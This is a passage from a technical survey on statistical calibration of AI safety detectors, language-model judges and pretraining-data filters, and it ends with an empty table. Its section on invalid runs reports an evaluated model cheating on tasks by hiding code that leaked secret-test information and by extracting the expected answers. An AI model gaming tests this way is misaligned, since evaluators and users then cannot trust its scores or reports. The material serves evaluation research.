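The loss for each labelled bad item is 1 if the detector accepts it (a miss) and 0 if the detector flags it. This loss meets the condition because tightening the threshold can turn a miss into a catch but never the reverse. With 200 labelled bad items and a 5% limit, the rule becomes (misses + 1)/201 ≤ 0.05, so the developer chooses the loosest threshold at which the detector misses at most nine of them.

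This guarantee holds only on average. If many developers each drew their own 200 bad items and followed the rule, their true miss rates would average no more than 5%, but about 45% of them would have a miss rate above 5%. Fixed-sequence testing on the same 200 items would allow only four misses, and at most 5% of developers would then exceed the limit. However, the stricter threshold would cause more false alarms.

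Experiments show the same spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied conformal risk control to software that outlines growths in images of the gut, with the aim of missing at most 10% of the affected pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. (Some of the spread comes from the limited number of test images.)

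An average guarantee may be enough for a developer who recalibrates every week and cares about total misses over a year. A developer who certifies one dataset for one customer draws only one calibration sample, so the high-probability guarantee is more useful.

### Why contamination can fall as the threshold loosens

Residual contamination isn't monotone in the threshold, because loosening it changes both the number of bad items accepted and the total number accepted. In the table above, moving from C to D accepts 70 more outputs, all of them good, so the share that is bad falls from 0.61% to 0.58%.

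That drop might be luck, but contamination in the pool itself can also fall as the threshold loosens. The stricter setting accepts 7,625 outputs, 25 of them bad, so its contamination is 0.33%. If a blind spot in the detector gave those 25 the lowest scores in the pool, a threshold that accepted only 500 outputs would still accept all 25, and its contamination would be 5%. Fixed-sequence testing would remain valid here, but a search that began at the 500-output threshold would probably stop at once and certify nothing.

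Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, show where the conformal argument fails. To keep contamination within a limit α, they score each accepted bad answer as 1 − α, each accepted good answer as −α and each rejected answer as 0. Contamination is within the limit exactly when the average score is zero or less. Tightening the threshold lowers this average when it rejects a bad answer but raises it when it rejects a good one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise as well as fall as the threshold tightens, the conformal rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

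*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two repairs. One replaces each item's loss with its worst value at the current threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee for finite samples, but it is useless for contamination. A good answer has a loss of 0 at a threshold strict enough to reject everything, so its worst loss is never below 0 and can't offset the loss from a bad answer. The average loss is then too high for any threshold to pass.

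The other repair, which Lin and Dong use, applies the same operation to the average loss instead of to each item, and its guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit. With a target of 15%, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical exam questions. Their method accepted 6 to 7 percentage points more answers than a method based on a conservative confidence bound, but it lacks the other method's assurance about any single calibration sample.

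*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers a possible way around the problem by splitting the original proof into two steps. First, monotonicity makes the method stable, meaning roughly that one more labelled item hardly changes the result. Second, stability alone is enough to control the loss. A method with a non-monotone loss can therefore have a guarantee too, if someone can prove it is stable.

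### Judges that abstain

These methods can also limit the errors of a language-model judge that gives no verdict when its confidence is low. Jung and colleagues used fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound. To measure confidence, they prompted the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the results. They sent each comparison first to a small model, Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral-7B's confidence was too low, and to GPT-4 only if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low.

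The target was an error rate of at most 10%, to be met with 90% confidence, and 90.8% of runs met it. Coverage was 55.7%. GPT-4 alone, using a threshold with no margin, covered only two points more and met the target less than half the time. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the target was an error rate of at most 20%, and the two cheaper models supplied 88% of the verdicts.

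*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studied judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct without seeing a reference answer. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again with a second threshold, and it abstains if it is still unsure. The table shows the results when Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, both answered the questions and judged the answers.

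| Study | Data | Target error | Result on new items | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Summaries | 10% | Target met in 90.8% of runs | 55.7% |
| Jung and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 20% | Error below 20% | 79.1% |
| Badshah and colleagues | TriviaQA | 10% | 8% on average | 63% |
| Badshah and colleagues | NQ-Open | 20% | 18% on average | 82% |
| Badshah and colleagues | HotpotQA | 20% | 18% on average | 74% |
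| Lin and Dong | Conversational questions | 15% | 14.3% on average | 46.2% |
| Lin and Dong | Medical exam questions | 15% | 13.8% on average | 58.7% |

Web search accounts for most of the coverage on the harder questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the same judge without web search could give a verdict on only 5% of answers at a 20% error target. At a 5% error target, it accepted essentially no HotpotQA answers even with web search.

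These coverage figures don't have the promised 95% confidence, because Badshah and colleagues searched up to a million pairs of thresholds and kept the pair with the most coverage without correcting for the search. They acknowledge this in an appendix and report that a Bonferroni correction would reduce coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. They argue, but haven't tested, that a less conservative correction would give results much closer to the uncorrected ones. This is plausible because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same answers.

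An average error of 18% also does not show that the 20% limit held in 95% of cases. The error rate typically varied by 1 or 2 points across the 100 splits, so some splits may have exceeded the limit. The labels are less certain than the percentages suggest, because another language model decided which answers matched the reference.

### When no method can meet the limit

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks how much a screen has to reject to meet a given limit. With π for prevalence and C for coverage, as before, at most αC of the pool can be bad and accepted. Every other bad item has to be among the rejected, which make up 1 − C of the pool. So π ≤ αC + (1 − C), and the share rejected must be at least

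(π − α)/(1 − α)

When the error limit is below the share of outputs that are bad, any detector must reject some minimum number of outputs to meet it, whatever the calibration method. In the running example, 5% of the 10,000 outputs are bad and at most 1% of accepted outputs may be bad, so the developer must reject at least 405. Rejecting only 405 is enough only if all of them are bad. The stricter setting rejects 2,375. On NQ-Open, where the models Kotte tested got 80% of answers wrong on average, a 10% limit requires rejecting at least 78% of answers.

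Kotte then tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of at most 20%. Some outputs were lists of names or database fields that could be partly right, so the losses weren't all 0 or 1 and the exact binomial test didn't apply. In the best of his three alternatives, the developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the next item's loss will be below α. If the true average loss is α or more, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%. Reaching ten units therefore certifies the threshold with 90% confidence.

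This method certified 80 of the 716 combinations, and none of the 80 exceeded its target on test data. Over five random splits, one of 409 certified combinations exceeded its target. Most of the certified combinations had losses that varied little.

Base error rates far above the targets, which Kotte gives as the main reason for the low number, can't be the whole explanation. On CoNLL, a dataset for finding names in news text, the minimum rejection at a 10% limit is about 28%, so a perfect confidence score would let the developer keep 72% of the outputs. But several of the scores Kotte tested on CoNLL were barely better than chance at telling good outputs from bad. If a score carries no information, contamination is the same at every threshold, and the only way to meet the limit is to reject everything. A developer who fails to certify a threshold therefore needs to know whether the limit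 is too strict or the detector is too weak, since more calibration labels won't solve either problem.

### When new items differ from the calibration sample

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration sample and the items they cover are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the combined items is equally likely. For a finished dataset, a developer can ensure this by drawing the sample from it at random. For a detector that screens future requests, the developer has to assume it, because it depends on what users will send, and an attacker who sees what gets through can deliberately violate the assumption.

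Without exchangeability, the certificate still holds for the pool the sample came from, but it gives no limit for a different pool. How much carries over depends on what has changed. If only the prevalence of bad items rises, contamination rises too, and a 1% limit on it may no longer hold. A limit on the miss rate would still hold, because the miss rate depends only on the bad items. If the bad items themselves change, neither limit is guaranteed.

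Kotte tested a severe change in the data by calibrating the threshold on one dataset, such as news text, and applying it to another, such as social media posts. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error still left 14 of 16 cases above the target, at every adjustment speed he tried. But the unscreened error rate on the new data was at least 40% in every case, so this was a much harder test than a gradual drift.

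Badshah and colleagues tested a milder change by repeating their web searches about three months later. Fewer than half of the top three pages for each question were the same. With the original thresholds, the error rate on HotpotQA at a 20% target was still 18%. The questions, answers and judge had not changed, and the new pages were evidently about as useful as the old ones, which the calibration could not have guaranteed.

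A method can keep its guarantee under any change if it receives the true label of every item, including those it rejected, but few developers have such labels. Kotte ran such a monitor on the same 16 cases, and it never exceeded the target, because it accepts items only while the accumulated evidence supports doing so.

Kotte proves that when labels arrive only for accepted items, no method that ever accepts anything can give the same guarantee against arbitrary change. The pool can turn bad at the moment the method accepts an item, and the labels that show this arrive only afterwards. A developer in this situation can also label a random sample of rejected items, or claim protection against only certain kinds of change.

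## Reporting scores when the judge makes errors

Evaluators often report a model's violation rate as the share of its outputs that a judge flags. That share includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out the bad outputs it misses. In the running example, where 5% of outputs are bad, the looser setting (80% sensitivity, 95% specificity) would give a violation rate of 8.75%, and the stricter setting (95% sensitivity, 80% specificity) would give 23.75%. Even a model with no bad outputs would score 5% at the looser setting and 20% at the stricter one.

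### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which estimates prevalence from the share of items flagged, also corrects a reported violation rate. Let p be the share of outputs that the judge flags. Bad outputs contribute πSe to it and good outputs contribute (1 − π)(1 − Sp), so

p = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

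The numerator subtracts the flag rate the judge would produce if every output were good. The denominator, known as *Youden's J*, is the rate at which the judge flags bad outputs minus the rate at which it flags good ones. In the example, J is 0.75 at both settings. The stricter setting's 23.75% corrects to (0.2375 − 0.20)/0.75, or 5%, and the looser setting's 8.75% also corrects to 5%. An evaluator who reports a pass rate can correct the violation rate first and then subtract it from 100%.

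The raw violation rate can be right by accident, because equal numbers of misses and false alarms cancel. This happens when the true rate π equals (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 20% at the looser setting. The raw rate is too high when π is below that value and too low when π is above it.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to peer review in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and wanted to know how often two reviewers of a paper make the same criticism. They used GPT-5.4 as the judge because there were about 65,000 pairs of criticisms to compare. A "positive" here is a pair that makes the same point, so neither class is bad, but the arithmetic is the same.

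On 164 pairs with trusted labels, the judge correctly labelled 61 of the 70 matching pairs and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs. Its sensitivity is 0.871, its specificity 0.968 and its J 0.840. If it labelled 10% of a larger set as matching, the corrected rate would be (0.10 − 0.032)/0.840, about 8.1%. The table shows how the correction changed the actual results.

| Criticisms by | Judge's raw rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
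|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0 to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3 to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2 to 25.4% |

The correction barely changes the last row because this judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is about 20%. It cuts the first row by almost half, so in the corrected figures AI reviewers repeat each other six times as often as humans do, rather than three and a half times.

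If no pairs matched, this judge would still call about 3.2% of them matching. An observed rate of 2% would therefore correct to −1.4%, and Kim and colleagues set negative results to zero. Such a zero means only that the judge found no more matches than its mistakes alone would be expected to produce. The 3.2% is also uncertain, since it comes from three mistakes in 94 pairs. With one mistake, the estimate for human reviewers would have been 5.7%, and with six it would have been zero. To account for this uncertainty in the table's intervals, Kim and colleagues redrew the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times and recalculated the result each time.

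The intervals don't account for differences between the calibration sample and the pool. The sample contained no pairs of human criticisms, and Kim and colleagues call it plausible but untested that the judge's error rates carry over to them. They may not, because 29% of the non-matching pairs in the calibration sample were different criticisms of the same part of a paper, which are probably the easiest to mistake for a match. By the judge's own labels, only about 9% of the non-matching human pairs were like this. If all three mistakes came from such pairs, the judge would make fewer mistakes on human pairs than the correction allows for, and the corrected rate would be nearly 6% instead of 3.4%. The sixfold difference between AI and human reviewers would then shrink back to about three and a half times.

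### Weak judges

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. With a J of 0.84, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.2 points in the corrected rate. If a judge flags 55% of bad outputs and 45% of good ones, J is 0.10 and the same error becomes 10 points. If J is close to zero, a small calibration sample may give a negative estimate of it, and then a higher observed rate produces a lower corrected rate.

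Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in p. Leaving out small adjustments, and with n outputs judged, m_bad labelled bad outputs and m_good labelled good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + π²Se(1 − Se)/m_bad + (1 − π)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m_good] / J²

If the evaluator calibrates the looser setting on 250 human-labelled outputs drawn at random from the running example, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, because 95% of outputs are good and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. The evaluator should therefore label more good outputs to narrow the interval, although a developer estimating residual contamination needs more bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about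 ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

An interval that ignores calibration looks much more precise but is wrong. The raw rate of 8.75% has a margin of about half a point, so its interval excludes the true rate of 5%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

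The evaluator could instead ignore the judge and report the rate among the 250 labelled outputs, which has a margin of only 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better, assuming it can grade unlimited outputs. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes helps only if it is right more than about 85% of the time and the true rate is not too far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

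### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It takes the share of unlabelled outputs that the judge flags and subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate was too high on the labelled ones. Suppose people find 15 bad outputs among the 250 labelled ones, while the judge flags 25 of those 250 and 8.7% of the unlabelled outputs. The judge's rate on the labelled outputs is 10% instead of 6%, which is 4 points too high, so the PPI estimate is 4.7%.

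PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the judge is:

estimate = (people's rate on the labelled outputs) + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the labelled outputs)

In the example, the judge flagged 10% of the labelled outputs but 8.7% of the rest, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly too many bad ones. PPI++ lowers people's 6% to allow for this. Setting λ to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The value with the lowest variance is

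λ = [n/(n + m)] × π(1 − π)J / [p(1 − p)]

where m is the number of labelled outputs and n the number of others. In practice, the evaluator estimates λ from the sample, and here it is about 0.45. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate falls back on people's labels instead of becoming wildly unstable.

| Method | Estimate from this sample | Typical 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 6.0% | ±2.7 points |
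| Rogan–Gladen | 4.3% | ±3.9 points |
| PPI | 4.7% | ±3.0 points |
| PPI++ | 5.4% | ±2.2 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen when the samples are large and the calibration sample is random, unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no standard estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. PPI++ also works for ratings, for which Rogan–Gladen has no direct equivalent.

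One study tested PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a tenth of the comparisons had labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen, and a 96-point interval excludes almost no possible win rates.

The judges in this test were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and using them seems to have given no benefit, even with PPI++. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points. The lack of benefit agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that human labels did better than corrected judges on Chatbot Arena.

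Despite these results, Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen, because it still works when the calibration sample has a different share of bad outputs from the pool. Suppose the evaluator calibrates on an older pool in which 30% of outputs were bad and the judge flagged 27.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. PPI would add those 2.5 points to the new pool's 8.75% and give 11.25%, more than twice the true rate and worse than no correction. Rogan–Gladen would give the true rate of 5%, because it uses only the judge's error rates on bad outputs and on good ones, which are the same in both pools.

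The two papers differ mainly on which calibration sample an evaluator is likely to have. If people can label a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, PPI++ is the better choice. If all the labels come from other outputs, PPI++ loses its guarantee, and Rogan–Gladen is valid only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new outputs as on the labeled ones.

### One calibration sample for several models

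Evaluators who compare many models want to calibrate the judge once and reuse the result. Rogan–Gladen permits this if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using maths and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points.

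| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | PPI++, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

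Shared calibration made the raw comparison worse in every row. The algebra shows why. When two models share the same sensitivity and specificity, subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels the numerator's correction and leaves

(raw score of A − raw score of B) / J

Shared calibration therefore enlarges the raw difference without changing its sign, as long as J is positive. This is the right correction if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, because its errors then shrink the true gap. In biology, the judges' error rates differed between the models. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and its raw scores put Qwen ahead even though Gemma 3 was better. Dividing by 0.38 nearly tripled the raw difference, and the 95% interval, from −49 to −19, included only values that favored Qwen.

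Calibrating separately for each model avoided the confident error, but the estimates were still unstable. With Mistral Large in biology, the separately calibrated Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the difference at about three times its true value of 4.8 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded that value. PPI++ is unbiased over repeated random samples, so some of this error may be due to chance in one set of labels, and one biology test can't show how often it happens.

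Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology the interval excludes zero with both judges, which is a clear warning against sharing calibration between models. In maths it includes zero, yet shared calibration showed Qwen ahead with intervals that excluded a tie. The check can therefore rule out sharing but can't establish that it is safe, especially when two models are nearly equal. It also requires labelled answers from every model, so it loses much of the saving in labelling work that made sharing attractive.

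### Runs flagged as invalid

The errors discussed so far concern answers that are clearly right or wrong by an agreed standard. Evaluators also have to decide what to do with a run in which the model got the right result by breaking the rules. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of advanced AI models, faced this choice in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model has a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

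METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

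The table gives METR's time horizon under three treatments of these runs. It also shows the result of each treatment on an invented task with ten runs, in which the model succeeded honestly twice, failed honestly three times and cheated successfully five times.

| Cheating runs count as | METR's time horizon (95% interval) | Success rate on the invented task | If one "honest" success was undetected cheating |
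|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 20% | 10% |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 40% | 25% |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | 70% | 70% |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which assumes the model could not have done the task honestly. This underestimates the model's ability if it cheated only because cheating was easier. But the resulting success rate is still the relevant one for a user who needs the work done as instructed, because they can't use a run that breaks the rules.

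Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have succeeded as often in them as in the runs that remain. If models cheat most when they are stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimate is too high. In METR's case, discarding also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

Counting cheating as success assumes that the model would have succeeded honestly every time, or that finding the exploit was itself the skill being measured. The second assumption could make sense in a test of hacking ability, but in a test of software engineering it means giving the model credit for work it didn't do.

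Undetected cheating counts as success under all three treatments, so it makes the first two estimates too high and leaves the third unchanged, as the last column of the table shows. So 11.3 hours is not a safe lower bound, even before allowing for the small number of tasks behind it. False alarms lower the first estimate because they turn honest successes into failures. METR gives no error rates for its detection of cheating, so readers can't correct for either error.

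The three time horizons differ far more than the three success rates in the invented example. A time horizon comes from fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and a few results on the longest tasks can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so 71 and 270 hours lie well beyond most of the data. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

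### Tests that reject correct solutions

Software benchmarks use a test suite instead of a judge, and the suite's errors are confined to particular problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

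If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved all 500 problems correctly would score about 84%. The real maximum could be higher, because a flawed test may reject some correct solutions and pass others. It could also be lower, because some of the 362 unaudited problems may have flawed tests too. OpenAI chose the 138 audited problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, and the audit is weak evidence of how many wrong programs pass.

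A Rogan–Gladen correction is risky here because every model is tested on the same 82 flawed problems. Suppose a weak model solves 300 of the 418 sound problems and none of the flawed ones, so its score of 60% is correct. An evaluator who assumed that the tests wrongly reject 16.4% of correct solutions would raise the score to about 72%. Repairing the flawed tests, or removing those problems and rescoring every model, avoids this mistake.

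The same audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. If a test accepts only one way of writing a correct solution, a model that has memorized the original solution passes while one that works out its own may fail, so the test favors memorization over programming skill.

### Leaked test questions

Test-set leakage, where a model sees evaluation questions in training, can raise its score even when the judge makes no mistakes. Developers and evaluators commonly look for leakage by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in a test question. They then remove the matching training documents or leave the affected questions out of the score. This search is an imperfect detector that finds copies well but often misses paraphrases. A translation of a question, or a maths problem with ships in place of trains, may share no long run of words with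 the original and still teach the model the answer.

For example, suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, 60 as exact copies and 40 as paraphrases. A model gets 60% of unseen questions right and 95% of leaked ones, whichever form it saw. Its raw score is 63.5%. Dropping the 60 questions that a search for exact copies finds lowers the score to 61.5%, which removes a little over half of the inflation. If paraphrases help the model less than exact copies do, less inflation remains.

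An evaluator who tested the search only on exact copies would estimate its sensitivity at 100%, even though it found only 60% of the leaked questions. The evaluator can measure its sensitivity to paraphrases by planting reworded questions in a sample of the training data, although these may be easier or harder to find than natural paraphrases. The evaluator can instead avoid leaks by writing new questions after the model's training data was collected, provided the new questions are as difficult as the old ones and don't just reword them.

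### What a report should state

Readers need the underlying counts to check a correction or apply a different method. For the running example, a report could state that the judge flagged 875 of 10,000 outputs, and that people labelled 250 outputs drawn at random and found 15 bad. It should also state that the judge flagged 12 of those 15 and 13 of the other 235. From these counts, PPI++ gives a violation rate of 5.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%.

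Under Fiedler's checklist, reports should name the estimator, give the size of the calibration sample and state whether several models shared it. They should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and say which sources of uncertainty the main interval includes. Reports that compare models should add the difference in J. If J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of switching to the estimator with the most convenient answer.

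The evaluator should also report the number of runs flagged as invalid, the rule for flagging them and the score under each treatment of those runs, as METR did. If the evaluator dropped any questions because of faulty tests or leakage, readers need to know which ones and whether every model was scored on the same remaining questions. Readers also need the exact prompts, because METR believes the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

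Readers should also know who could change the report before publication. METR states at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

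## Filtering pretraining data

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict text in a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents. A developer who doesn't want a model to know something can try to remove the documents that teach it. A detector flags the documents to remove, and the model learns from any unwanted ones the detector misses.

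Unlike most people who screen data, the developer can train a second model on the unfiltered corpus and compare how well the two models answer questions about the filtered subject. This measures the combined effect of the documents the filter missed, without anyone having to find them. But each threshold tested requires another training run, so researchers test only a few, on fairly small models.

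### A blocklist followed by a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning specialist biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They used the topics of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark written by experts, as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, because developers can't recall them after release.

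The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers known to contain the target knowledge. It immediately accepts any document that contains fewer than two of these terms, and it accepted 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents this way. The other 34.5 million can go to a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

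The classifier splits long documents into chunks and rejects a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold that removed about 5% of the documents for annealing, a final stage of training on higher-quality text. They deliberately over-filtered to keep misses low. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 2% of the annealing documents and less than 1% of the pretraining documents. If the scores were calibrated, 0.0105 would suit a developer who considers a miss about 94 times as bad as losing a good document, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't derive the threshold from such a comparison.

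The second stage of any cascade can add to the first stage's misses but cannot recover them. If the blocklist catches 98% of bad documents and the classifier recognises 90% of those, together they catch about 88%.

The blocklist caught 98.0% of the bad documents in a test set made up of scientific papers and versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. It caught 98.2% in a second test set that also included web pages, but the added pages all came from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so this figure doesn't show how well it works on the web. The published counts imply that it missed about 194 bad documents in each set, and the rate rose only because the second set included about a thousand bad web pages. This problem is called verification bias, and it leaves the blocklist's sensitivity on ordinary web text unknown. A page that explained the same facts in plain English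 might contain none of the 6,178 terms.

The labels on those web pages allow a rough estimate of how many bad documents the blocklist missed. A language model judged about 75,000 flagged web pages and called 11.4% of them bad. If those pages were typical of all 34.5 million flagged documents, the blocklist caught about 3.9 million bad documents, along with nearly eight good ones for each bad one. It would have missed about 80,000 if it caught 98% of all bad documents, and about 440,000 if it caught 90%. People could support the 98% figure by reading about 14,000 randomly chosen documents that the blocklist accepted and finding none bad.

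O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using different filters for pretraining and annealing. They tested the target knowledge both by showing the model four possible answers together and by scoring each answer without showing the others. Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Target knowledge, answers shown together | Target knowledge, answers scored separately | Average of general benchmarks |
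|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Every filtered model was close to guessing when the answers were scored separately, but about 10 points better than guessing when the answers appeared together. Some of that advantage may come from skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, but the remaining ones may contain subtler clues.

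The filters had little effect on general ability. The apparent gains in the third and fourth rows come mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and may just be variation between training runs.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on text of their choice. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the target papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the best existing methods could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

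They concede that 10,000 steps isn't much for an attacker who already has the equipment to run 100, but argue that suitable text may be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. This argument is only partly convincing, because the papers in those datasets came from PubMed, a public index, and much of the money presumably paid experts to write questions.

### Comparing classifiers and thresholds

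Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tried six kinds of classifier for identifying harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The one that used the least compute searched for names on a list, and the one that used the most prompted a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether a document broke written rules.

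The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. The large model did best on these, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, so it doesn't show how many harmful documents a classifier misses. A classifier that scores 0.94 could miss anywhere from none to about 11% of them.

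The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned it with the small one. They trained models on text filtered by the small classifier alone, by the small classifier together with the list of names, and by a two-step filter that added the large model. Adding the names gave no consistent benefit. The two-step filter did worse than no filter, producing models with slightly more knowledge of the target than models trained on unfiltered text.

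This is odd, because the large model had ranked first on the synthetic documents. If it only rechecked documents the small classifier had flagged, it would have wrongly cleared some of them, but that would explain a weaker effect, not a reversed one. Some of the result may be noise. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. If so, the F1 scores are a poor guide for choosing a filter.

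They then trained models on data filtered by the small classifier at a range of thresholds. At their chosen threshold of 0.939, accuracy on questions about the target fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science and general knowledge, though the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. This threshold isn't comparable to the 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* because the scores come from different classifiers.

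Chen and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy as a 33% relative reduction. The questions had four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that baseline and the filtered model 5.8 points, which is a third less. The same calculation can be applied to the blocklist-only model in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Test | Margin above guessing, unfiltered | Margin above guessing, filtered | Reduction in margin |
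|---|---|---|---|
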